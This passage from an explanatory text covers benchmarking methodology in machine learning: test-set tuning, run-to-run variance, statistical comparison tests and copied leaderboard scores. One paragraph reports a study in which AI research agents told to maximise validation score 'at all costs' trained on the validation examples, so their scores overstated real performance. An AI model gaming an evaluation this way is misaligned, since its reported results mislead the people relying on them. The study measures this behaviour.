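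Koleiev and colleagues built two versions of their own model, which uses gradient-boosted trees. Both versions add groups of molecular features one at a time and then tune the hyperparameters by Bayesian optimisation. The honest version judges each step by cross-validation on the training data, and the other judges it by the test data. These are some of the results (lower is better for lipophilicity, higher for the rest):

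| Property | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance by liver microsomes | 0.554 | 0.631 | 14 | 1 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.842 | 0.872 | 10 | 1 |
| Liver injury | 0.860 | 0.942 | 16 | 2 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.511 | 0.511 | 5 | 5 |
| Bioavailability | 0.674 | 0.715 | 21 | 21 |

The version tuned on the test set reached the top three on 10 of the 22 leaderboards, and the version tuned without it did so on 2. Even the latter's ranks are slightly inflated, because Koleiev and colleagues counted the best rank among three stages of development, which is also selecting by test score.

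Koleiev and colleagues tuned one model on the test data and left its rivals as they were. In the same situation, Fregonara and colleagues found that 18 of 40 architectures gained a place, so the two results don't conflict. Koleiev and colleagues' model rose much further in the rankings, probably because the search was adaptive and the test sets are small. *Current Methods for Drug Property Prediction in the Real World* (2023) lists 221 test molecules for microsomal clearance and 840 for lipophilicity. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the test set for volume of distribution also has 221 molecules and the test-tuned version fell there from 11th to 13th.

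Two real entries, GradientBoost and XGBoost, had accidentally gained places in the same way. Their developer had called a function that split the whole dataset again before tuning, so some test molecules ended up in the validation data. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the call, GradientBoost dropped from first to third on one leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth on another.

These two were among ten models that Koleiev and colleagues collected from the top three places on all the leaderboards. They used only the public code and instructions, without asking the developers for help. Four models failed because the code was missing or would not install or run. A fifth, MiniMol, which was first on seven leaderboards, failed because its pretraining data still contained test molecules. Its developers had tried to remove them, but their matching missed molecules recorded without their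 three-dimensional arrangement. Only three models passed every check. One of them, MapLight, uses the same features for every property and is in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more than the deliberately test-tuned model. So a strong method can do well on these leaderboards without test tuning.

### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

A test set can also become less reliable when nobody tunes on it directly, because thousands of researchers see the published scores and build on the methods that scored best. To look for this effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10, according to Fregonara and colleagues, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. *Model Similarity Mitigates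 Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that newer models also did better on the new test sets, even though researchers had had more time to adapt them to the old ones. Slight differences between the old and new images therefore explain the drop better than overfitting does.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a contest, but the final ranking uses separate data. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

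There are several plausible reasons why reusing a test set can cause less overfitting than the worst case. Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so, as with correlated configurations, the top score is less likely to be due to luck. Feldman and colleagues prove that the worst case itself is milder when there are many classes. And most successful ideas can be described in a few words, which is too little information to capture many quirks of a test set.

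Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the last explanation with AI research agents. On eight datasets, a Claude agent improved a model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only the model's validation score after each round. The model's scores on hidden data improved along with its validation scores throughout. A second agent, given the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, came within 5% of the first agent's validation result or beat it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score "at all costs", many trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on hidden data.

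An adaptive search alone is therefore not enough to cause serious overfitting. In the main experiments, the validation sets had at least 5,000 examples (or 5 million tokens for language modelling), while several of the drug leaderboards have about 200 test molecules.

### When there is no obvious validation data

In *domain generalisation*, researchers train a model on several data sources, called domains, and test it on one it has never seen. With the PACS dataset, for example, they might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test on sketches. Validation data from the training domains may not show which configuration works best on sketches, but using sketches to choose one would mean tuning on the domain that is supposed to be unseen.

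Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that many papers did not explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, which left open the possibility that they had used the test domain. They compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of each training domain and picks the configuration with the best accuracy on the combined held-out parts. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
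- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without each training domain in turn, scores the model on the missing one and averages the results. It assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones in the way they differ from each other.
- *Test-domain validation*, or *oracle* selection, picks the configuration that does best on held-out examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to 20 configurations per method, with no choice of checkpoints.

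They then ran nine methods on seven datasets in a common framework, DomainBed, with 20 random configurations for each method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 trained networks. One method was plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. IRM, a well-known rival, looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. These are average accuracies over the seven datasets:

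| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 (8th) | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 (6th) | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 (2nd) | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, plain training beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best published result. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that some of the other methods might improve with the same changes.

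IRM's rise from eighth to second shows that tuning on the test set can change a ranking even when every method is tuned that way. Nearly all of the rise comes from Colored MNIST, a set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. Oracle selection raised IRM's score there from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised plain training's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Without this dataset, IRM would be last of the nine under oracle selection. Lucky test examples did not cause the rise, because the final scores came from different examples than the selection did. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data from the same source, so their reassuring result does not apply to datasets like Colored MNIST.

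Researchers have since looked for better rules for choosing configurations using only the training domains. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed one on two image datasets and finalized it before testing it on two others. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 configurations with the best training-domain validation scores, and among them favors those that perform well and consistently when each domain is left out. Over 14 new test domains, the configurations it chose scored 0.10 points higher on average than those chosen by ordinary training-domain validation (interval −0.69 to +0.96, weighting the two datasets equally), but lower on nine of the domains.

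No rule that chooses a checkpoint using only the training data can work for every possible test domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose two checkpoints give different labels to some input. One possible test domain contains only that input with the first checkpoint's label, and another contains only that input with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule must sometimes choose wrongly. A rule can still help if real domains differ in regular ways, but that is an assumption about the data.

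The field still has no single convention for model selection. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses training-domain validation and does not use test-domain data for any choice. *Moment Alignment* (2025) puts oracle results in its main text and training-domain results in an appendix, arguing that nobody would deploy a model without trying it on a little data from the new domain. That may well be true, but anyone with labelled examples from the new domain could also train on them, so a fair comparison would then include methods that do. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats oracle selection as leakage and recommends testing on several unseen domains at once, because one configuration is less likely to fit them all by chance.

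## Random variation and statistical tests of a difference

Even with clean data and equal tuning, chance can put the wrong method first, as Fregonara and colleagues showed when their repeated runs gave conflicting rankings. Researchers can use a statistical test to check whether a lead is larger than random variation, but only if they let the relevant factors vary between runs.

### What varies from run to run

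Several things can change a method's score without any change to the method:

- *Data split*: which examples end up in the training, validation and test data.
- *Initial weights*: the random numbers from which a neural network starts training.
- *Data order*: the sequence in which the network sees the training examples. Random augmentation has a similar effect, as does dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
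- *Tuning run*: which configurations a search happens to try, and so which one it picks.
- *Hardware and numerical effects*: processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources separately on five tasks, including photograph classification, two GLUE language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They changed the seed of one source 200 times and kept the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew each training set with replacement and tested on examples they had not drawn. For tuning, they repeated the whole search 20 times with each of three search methods. To measure numerical noise, they did another 200 runs with every seed fixed.

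Changing the data split produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order or repeating the tuning. These variances do not add up to the total, because the sources interact. The spread from redrawing the data was close to what Raschka's formula for test accuracy predicts, so most of it came from the limited number of test examples. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that, on some of these tasks, the total variation was about as large as the individual improvements in the record score over time.

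They noticed that different graphics processors and different versions of PyTorch gave different results, so they kept both fixed, but they did not measure the effect of hardware. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports that Pham and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 2.9% from hardware and software alone. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent could change a model's performance substantially. Even if fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on one machine, the score may therefore not be typical.

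### Why extra seeds are not enough

Many papers average over several seeds but keep the same data split and the same tuned configuration. All their runs then share whatever luck that split and that configuration brought. Suppose a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ when everything varies, and any two of the $k$ runs have correlation $\rho$ because of what they share. The variance of their average is

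$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. With $\sigma=1$ point, $\rho=0.5$ and ten runs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.74 points. The researcher sees only the spread among the ten runs, which has an expected variance of $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and so would report a standard error of about 0.22 points.

In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated a method's performance, at best, about as well as two runs that varied everything, including the tuning. When only the data split varied, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 10 of those full runs. When everything except the tuning varied, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 100 full runs, and took 21 hours instead of the 1,070 needed to repeat the tuning each time. Varying the split along with the seed needs no extra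 training, so there is little reason not to do it unless a benchmark prescribes a fixed split.

The effect of the seed differs greatly between settings. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers on three datasets, 50 times for each combination, and found that the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports much more variation for a language model fine-tuned with LoRA and scored on 1,000 test items. The limited number of items gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In the tasks that Bouthillier and colleagues studied, the data mattered more than the seed, so researchers can't assume in advance which source of variation will be larger.

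Researchers also cannot assume that scores follow a normal distribution. Coakley and Gundersen ran each of their experiments with 100 seeds, and 71 of the 122 score distributions they tested departed significantly from normal. Nearly all the strong departures were in time-series forecasting, where unusually bad runs were also almost three times as common as in image classification. Researchers who do only three or five runs would usually not see these bad runs. Coakley and Gundersen kept the data split and hardware fixed, so their results cover only part of the total variation.

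### How often one method beats another

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing methods by $P(A>B)$, the probability that method A scores higher than method B when each runs once with a new split and new seeds. Researchers can estimate it from $k$ pairs of scores $(a_i,b_i)$ as the share of pairs that A wins:

$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[a_i>b_i]$$

Within a pair, both methods use the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds. If the test set is easy, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little. The variance of the difference between scores $a$ and $b$ is $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$, so the more the two scores move together, the fewer runs the researcher needs.

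Suppose A wins 22 of 29 pairs, so its estimated probability of winning is 0.76. Resampling the pairs with replacement, as in the bootstrap correction, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.90. Bouthillier and colleagues would conclude that A is better because the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements well on their five tasks. For independent, normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probability of 0.75 means that A's mean score is about one standard deviation higher. The rule is fairly lenient because only the upper end has to exceed 0.75. In this example, the true probability could easily be 0.65.

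They calculated that 29 runs per method are enough to detect a true probability of 0.75 that A beats B, with a 5% risk of missing it, while detecting a true probability of 0.55 requires more than 700. The calculation assumes a test that compares every score of A with every score of B. Counting wins only within pairs uses less information. A would then need 20 wins out of 29 to pass, and with a true probability of 0.75 it would fall short about one time in six.

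Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different rules lead to the wrong conclusion:

| Rule for declaring A better | False wins | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough lead in one run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Large enough lead in the average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| $P(A>B)$ from 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

In the first two rules, a "large enough" lead is about twice the standard deviation of a single run, which matches the average published improvement. Averaging 50 runs makes much smaller leads detectable, but a researcher who still requires a lead that large will miss them.

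### Overlapping folds and the corrected t-test

Cross-validation gives a score difference for each of $k$ folds. A researcher can divide the mean difference $\bar d$ by its standard error $s/\sqrt k$ and compare the resulting $t$ with a standard threshold. The threshold assumes that the differences are independent, but in ten-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. As with runs that share a split, the spread of the differences understates the uncertainty.

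Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction for $J$ random splits with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples each. The formula for correlated runs implies that the variance of the mean difference is the expected sample variance $s^2$ multiplied by

$$\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, the share of the data used for testing. This would be exact if the loss on a test example depended on the size of the training set but not on which examples it contains. The corrected statistic is then

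$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac1J+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2}}$$

Suppose method A leads by 1.2 points on average over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The naive calculation gives $t=1.2/(1.5/\sqrt{10})=2.53$, which is above the 5% threshold of 2.26. With the correction, $n_2/n_1=1/9$ and $t=1.2/(1.5\sqrt{1/10+1/9})=1.74$, so the lead is no longer significant.

The naive test also becomes more misleading as the number of splits grows. With 100 random splits of the same proportions, and the same mean and standard deviation, the naive $t$ would be 8.0. The corrected $t$ would be 2.30, just above its threshold of 1.98, and could not exceed 2.4 even with more splits. In simulations with small samples from a letter-recognition dataset, Nadeau and Bengio found that the naive test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false-positive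 rate was about right or slightly low.

Researchers often apply the correction to ordinary cross-validation, as in the ten-fold example, although Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits whose test sets can overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula estimates the variance of a k-fold cross-validation result without bias for every data distribution. The corrected test is therefore an approximation, but it is much safer than the naive one.

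### From a p-value to a difference that matters

A *Bayesian* analysis gives the probability of each possible true difference given the data, whereas a significance test shows how surprising a result would be if the methods were equally good. If the researcher treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand and uses the same correction, the true difference in the ten-fold example has a $t$-distribution centred on 1.2 points with a scale of 0.69. The probability that A is better is then 94%. If the researcher considers differences under half a point irrelevant, there is an 83% chance that A is better by at least that much, a 15% chance that the methods are practically equal, and a 2% chance that B is better by at least that much. These probabilities are more informative than "not significant", although they depend on the same approximation.

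Whether a difference is large enough to matter depends on how people will use the predictions. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance for drug discovery, where chemists use predicted properties to decide which molecules to make. Its example uses a dataset of 2,173 compounds with measured solubility in water. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had an average error 0.07 logarithmic units higher than ChemProp, a neural network. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to tell from this number whether it should matter to a chemist.

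Ash and colleagues therefore used each model as a filter that keeps compounds with a predicted solubility above 100 micromolar, a typical requirement for oral drugs. The compounds that passed were about equally likely to be truly soluble with either model. But ChemProp found 17 percentage points more of the soluble compounds (interval 15 to 19), so a team using LightGBM would have discarded many more good candidates. Models that differ little on a general metric can still differ greatly in use. A version of ChemProp trained on several properties at once had an average error only 0.02 units higher than the single-property version, but it found 8 percentage points fewer of the soluble compounds.

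Ash and colleagues recommend five rounds of five-fold cross-validation and treat the 25 scores as "sufficiently independent" for standard tests. They base this on an experiment in which the procedure came reasonably close to a more accurate one that needs much more computation. Their recommendation conflicts with the work of Nadeau and Bengio, whose correction would make the intervals about 2.7 times as wide. The 17-point gap in Ash and colleagues' main example would still be clear after this correction, with an interval of roughly 12 to 22, but the correction would matter for smaller gaps, such as the 2-point difference in precision between the two versions of ChemProp.

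### Several methods on several datasets

Most papers compare more than two methods on more than one dataset. Averaging accuracies over datasets is risky, because a point on an easy dataset may not mean the same as a point on a hard one, and one extreme result can dominate. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends ranks instead. For two methods, he suggests the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference and compares the rank sums of each method's wins. For $k$ methods on $N$ datasets, the *Friedman test* ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and uses the mean ranks $R_j$:

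$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

This value increases as the mean ranks move further apart. Overlapping folds are not a problem here, because cross-validation is used only to compute the score on each dataset, and the datasets are the independent sample.

A significant Friedman test shows that some methods differ but not which ones. Testing every pair at the 5% level invites false positives: ten methods make 45 pairs, and about two of these would look significant even if all ten were equally good. The *Nemenyi test* allows for this by requiring the mean ranks of two methods to differ by at least

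$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ grows with the number of methods. *Holm's procedure* is more powerful if the researcher only wants to compare one method with each of the others. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/(k-1)$, the next with $0.05/(k-2)$, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.

Demšar's example compares four versions of the decision-tree method C4.5 on 14 datasets. The default version had a mean rank of 3.14. Tuning the setting *m* gave 2.00, tuning the setting *cf* gave 2.89, and tuning both gave 1.96. The Friedman test found a significant difference among the four versions. The Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any two of them, because the largest gap was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. But Holm's procedure found that the default was significantly worse than both versions with a tuned *m*. Holm's procedure can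 detect more here because it compares only the default with each other version, which takes three comparisons instead of six. This is legitimate only if the researcher chose the default as the reference before seeing the results. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) later described more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

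Demšar also warns against counting only the datasets on which one method's win is statistically significant. If method A beat method B on each of a thousand datasets, but never significantly, that count would be zero despite overwhelming evidence that A is better.

### Rankings that depend on what else is in the table

Mean ranks have a weakness too, because a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on datasets 1 to 3 and B beats A on datasets 4 and 5. The researcher then adds a third method, C, which comes last on the first three datasets and between B and A on the other two. The researcher next adds a sixth dataset, on which A is first, C second and B third.

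| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, five datasets | **1.40** | 1.60 | |
| A, B and C, five datasets | 1.80 | **1.60** | 2.60 |
| A, B and C, six datasets | **1.67** | 1.83 | 2.50 |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although neither method's scores have changed, and adding one dataset puts A ahead again. These gaps are far too small to be significant, since the Nemenyi test would require a gap in mean rank of 1.48 with three methods and five datasets. But the gap between two methods' mean ranks depends on the other methods, so the choice of competitors can affect whether a difference passes the test. Applying the Wilcoxon test to each pair and correcting with Holm's procedure avoids much of this problem, because each uncorrected $p$-value depends only on the two methods being compared. The correction still depends on how many pairs the researcher tests.

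Leaderboards that combine many benchmarks have a similar problem when some of the benchmarks are nearly the same. Lin and Lin collected scores that developers had reported for 354 configurations of AI models on 148 benchmarks (*Balance of Benchmarks*, 2026). Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, so the table was about 10% full. They added four exact copies of one benchmark, ranked the models again, and did the same for seven other benchmarks. Copies contain no new information, so ideally no model's rank would change.

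| How the scores are combined | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Plain average of standardised scores | 5.9 |
| Common ability scale, equal weights | 1.95 |
| Common ability scale, less weight for similar benchmarks | 0.63 |

The common scale accounts for each benchmark's difficulty by fitting a curve that predicts scores on it from a model's overall ability. The last method also gives less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resemble those of others. Even with this weighting, the largest shift was 44 places.

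The weighting stopped helping when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies. The average shift was then 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. The five identical benchmarks share one weight, so if a model has a score only on the original, that score gets a fifth of the weight. When Lin and Lin calculated the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had scores, the average shift fell to 0.15 places. Neither form of weighting clearly improved predictions of how models would rank on unseen benchmarks, so the reason to use it is that it protects against duplicates.

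### When only one training run is affordable

Researchers who can train each method only once can still use *McNemar's test* to find out which of the two trained models is better. It compares the models on the test examples that exactly one of them gets right. For the classifiers from the start, with accuracies of 94.0% and 95.0% on 10,000 photographs, suppose that only the new one is right on 350 photographs and only the old one on 250. If the models were equally accurate, these 600 photographs would split about evenly. The difference of 100 is $100/\sqrt{600}\approx4.1$ standard deviations, so the new model is almost certainly better on photographs of this kind.

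To conclude that the new method is better, the researchers also need to know how much scores vary between training runs. They might estimate this from smaller models or from published repetitions of a similar experiment. If both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the lead should exceed about $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.8\sigma$. For the values of $\sigma$ that Huang measured, this threshold ranges from 0.4 to 1.9 points, so a one-point lead would be convincing in the setting where scores varied least but not in the one where they varied most. These thresholds are too low if the data split and the tuning run also vary.

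Without an estimate of how much results vary between runs, a single run is a weak basis for choosing a winner. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares variants of a tool that breaks a language model's internal signals into simpler features. The same variant won with all three training seeds on only 9 of 34 metrics. The study used one seed for another set of comparisons with longer training, because repeating them would have taken too much compute.

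Measurements taken during training do not make up for having few runs. Huang tried to make comparisons more precise by adjusting final scores for each run's early validation loss. With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals in eight of nine comparisons, by at most 8.8%, but with ten runs it widened them in all nine.

If the models are small enough to train several times, it may be better to train each method once on many datasets than many times on one. The Wilcoxon test can use one difference per dataset, and the datasets provide independent evidence about whether one method's advantage extends to other problems. However, Demšar asks for reliable scores on each dataset, which single runs don't provide, so the test may miss a small but real advantage.

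## Copied scores and maintained leaderboards

Many researchers copy published scores for older methods into their own table, instead of running those methods, and add a row for the new one. This saves a lot of computing. Moreau, in the 2026 talk *Reproducibility in AI benchmarking*, points out that otherwise each research group rebuilds the same preprocessing, baselines and evaluation. Copying also protects researchers from the charge that they ran a rival method badly, since the scores usually come from that method's developers. Sometimes they have no alternative. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the example of the first LLaMA paper, where the scores of PaLM and Chinchilla had to be copied because neither model was publicly available.

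The copied rows come from different experiments, although their shared dataset name and metric make them look comparable. These experiments differ more as a field's data, code and usual practices change.

### Learning from relational databases

Relational learning makes predictions from linked database tables. A shop might use its tables of customers, products and orders to predict which customers will stop buying. Most research on such predictions uses a benchmark called RelBench, whose first version has 21 forecasting tasks on seven databases. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, which the company Prior Labs released in August 2026, cites nine papers in this field that copy their baselines' scores. Prior Labs admits it did the same in one of its own recent papers, "in pursuit of 'comparability'".

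The scores for yes-or-no tasks are ROC AUC values. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positive examples that a model catches against the share of negative ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for saying yes varies. The area under this curve (AUC) is, as before, the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order. With $n_+$ positive examples, $n_-$ negative ones and a predicted score $s$ for each,

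$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\ \sum_{j\in -}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

Two positive and three negative examples make six pairs. A model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 5/6, or 83 points out of 100, and one that gives every example the same score has 50.

Prior Labs found several reasons why the copied rows in this field don't match:

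- *Data versions.* In February 2026, RelBench's maintainers fixed a task called user-ignore, in which information from the future had leaked into the data. Methods re-evaluated on the corrected task scored two to six points lower than their papers had reported. A new method run on the corrected data would look that much worse than it should next to copied rows, so copying can also hide an improvement.
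- *Test conditions.* RelBench freezes each database at a fixed date. Some methods instead use everything recorded up to the moment of each prediction, which in the Formula 1 database can mean years of additional races. Switching one such model to RelBench's rule lowered its AUC by more than ten points on two tasks. The two rules give the same result on the other six databases.
- *Tuning.* Two graph networks, RelGNN and RelGT, build on an older one, GraphSAGE. Their developers tuned them but compared them with published GraphSAGE scores from runs without tuning. The settings released for RelGNN imply a grid of over 25,000 combinations, and its paper does not explain how anyone chose among them.
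- *Averages.* Papers divide regression errors by those of different reference models before averaging, and several leave out between three and six of the 21 tasks.

Copying also spreads mistakes. In the results for RelBench's second version, a LightGBM baseline scored exactly 50 points on one type of task. Prior Labs found that the model had received only missing values at test time.

### What changed when one team reran everything

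Prior Labs' remedy is RelArena, a framework that runs every method on the same version of the data under RelBench's rule. It accepts two kinds of entry. For a *model*, the developers supply only a search space, and the framework samples configurations from it, trains them and selects the best on validation data. For a *system*, the developers may use their own tuning procedure. Comparing models therefore gives evidence about the methods themselves, while comparing systems shows which complete pipeline predicts best.

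The table compares published scores with RelArena's own runs. The numbers are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten of eleven pairwise comparisons.

| Method | From published scores | From RelArena's runs |
|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 |
| TabPFN-Rel | 1810 | 1851 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 |
| GraphSAGE | 1691 | 1714 |
| LightGBM without the linked tables | 1324 | 1365 |

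RelGNN falls from first place to fourth, and GraphSAGE overtakes both networks that were meant to improve on it. Tuning GraphSAGE with up to four configurations raised its rating by only 23 points, so the untuned baseline explains little of RelGNN's published lead. Most of the change comes from RelGNN's own drop. Prior Labs had to rewrite RelGNN's training code, which its developers had not released, and tried at most ten configurations, which may be far too few for such a large search space. So RelGNN may be weaker than its paper suggests, or Prior Labs may have run it badly. RelGT's drop is harder to explain, because the new runs closely follow its developers' code and tuning. RelArena has run each method with only one seed, and the confidence intervals of RelGT and GraphSAGE overlap.

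Prior Labs also has a disclosed conflict of interest because it developed TabPFN-Rel, the top-ranked model. However, anyone can inspect the code, and RT-PluRel, a system contributed by a Stanford researcher, ranks above TabPFN-Rel when both kinds of entry compete.

A framework like this makes it easy to add a missing baseline. One of RelArena's baselines uses no features and predicts a constant for each user from that user's history. It scored 84.0 points on the corrected user-ignore task, ahead of RelGNN at 80.5 and RelGT at 78.2.

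RelArena has not equalized tuning budgets. It nominally allows 24 hours per task, but RelGT needed over 40 hours on one task that LightGBM finished in under 30 seconds.

### How a maintained benchmark works

Adding a method to a well-run benchmark goes roughly like this:

1. The framework loads a numbered version of the data with fixed splits.
2. The developer wraps the method in a standard interface, typically one function that trains and one that predicts.
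3. The framework tunes the method within the shared search budget.
4. It stores the predictions and scores them with the same code as everyone else's.
5. The maintainers check the entry against their rules (RelArena, for instance, requires public preprocessing scripts and forbids search spaces tailored to single datasets) and add it to the existing rows.

When the maintainers correct a dataset or fix a bug, they raise the version number and rerun the affected methods. Without these reruns, a leaderboard is just a larger collection of copied scores. If the maintainers store each method's predictions, they can apply a new metric or a corrected scoring routine without retraining.

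OpenML is a public website where people share experiments described in a standard way. A *task* combines a dataset with a target and fixed splits, and a *flow* describes the program that makes the predictions (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025, *OpenML*). Users run the flow on their own computers and upload the predictions, and the server calculates the scores. This removes differences in splits and metric code, but not in tuning. Users also have the test labels, so the server can't detect whether somebody tuned on them. Bischl and colleagues say that OpenML cannot guarantee full reproducibility.

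Moreau presents benchopt, a tool that standardises how benchmark code fits together. Each benchmark has one file for the objective, which computes the metrics, and a separate file for each dataset and each method. To add a new method, a researcher writes one file, and benchopt reuses the other methods' stored results if the set-up has not changed. Whoever writes the benchmark still chooses the splits and the tuning, and these choices may be poor.

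TabArena, a leaderboard for prediction from single tables, standardizes nearly every part of the comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose its datasets by hand and, where they could, agreed on implementations and search spaces with the methods' developers.

| | OpenML | benchopt | TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and splits | fixed for each task | set by each benchmark's author | 51 datasets with 9 or 30 splits each |
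| Method code | any program, with a description | one file per method | tested implementations in one library |
| Tuning | up to the user | up to the benchmark's author | default plus 200 random configurations |
| Scoring | server scores uploaded predictions | shared objective file | shared evaluation code |
| Stored for reuse | predictions and settings | results of earlier runs | validation and test predictions |

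If a benchmark fixes too few splits, the results of every paper that uses it depend on the same chance choice of data. Moreau describes a comparison of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on restaurant and shop reviews. RoBERTa usually did slightly better but occasionally failed badly, so BERT was better on average even though RoBERTa came out ahead in 70 to 80% of single-split comparisons.

### Validation and ensembling in TabArena

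TabArena uses nested cross-validation. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples, it repeats three-fold outer cross-validation ten times, which gives 30 splits. Within each split, it scores every configuration by eight-fold cross-validation. A method with 201 configurations can therefore require 201 × 8 × 30 = 48,240 trained models on one small dataset.

TabArena keeps the winning configuration's eight models and averages their predictions instead of retraining that configuration, except for *foundation models*, which come already trained on many other tables. For most methods, it also combines several configurations, weighting them by how much they help on the validation data. This *post-hoc ensembling* needs no further training because the predictions are already stored.

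CatBoost ranks first with tuning alone but fourth with post-hoc ensembling, behind TabM (a neural network), LightGBM and RealMLP (another neural network), in that order. Averaging cancels out errors that the configurations don't share, so a method whose configurations disagree more has more to gain.

Erickson and colleagues conclude that a benchmark without post-hoc ensembling misrepresents what the methods can do. This is true of the methods' best possible accuracy, but an ensemble takes longer to make each prediction, so the ranking in which CatBoost wins is more useful to somebody who needs one fast model.

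Erickson and colleagues also replaced cross-validation with a single holdout. All the methods then did much worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of those that already combine several models internally. They present this as evidence for nested cross-validation, but it is only partly that, because their version both picks configurations more reliably and turns the final predictor into an average of eight models. Retraining a single model after cross-validation would show how much each change contributes.

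The choice of datasets also affects rankings. TabPFNv2, a foundation model, can handle only the 33 of the 51 datasets that have at most 10,000 training examples and 500 features. It beats the other methods on these by a wide margin, so its overall rank depends on how the maintainers fill in its missing results for the other 18.

### One language model, several scores

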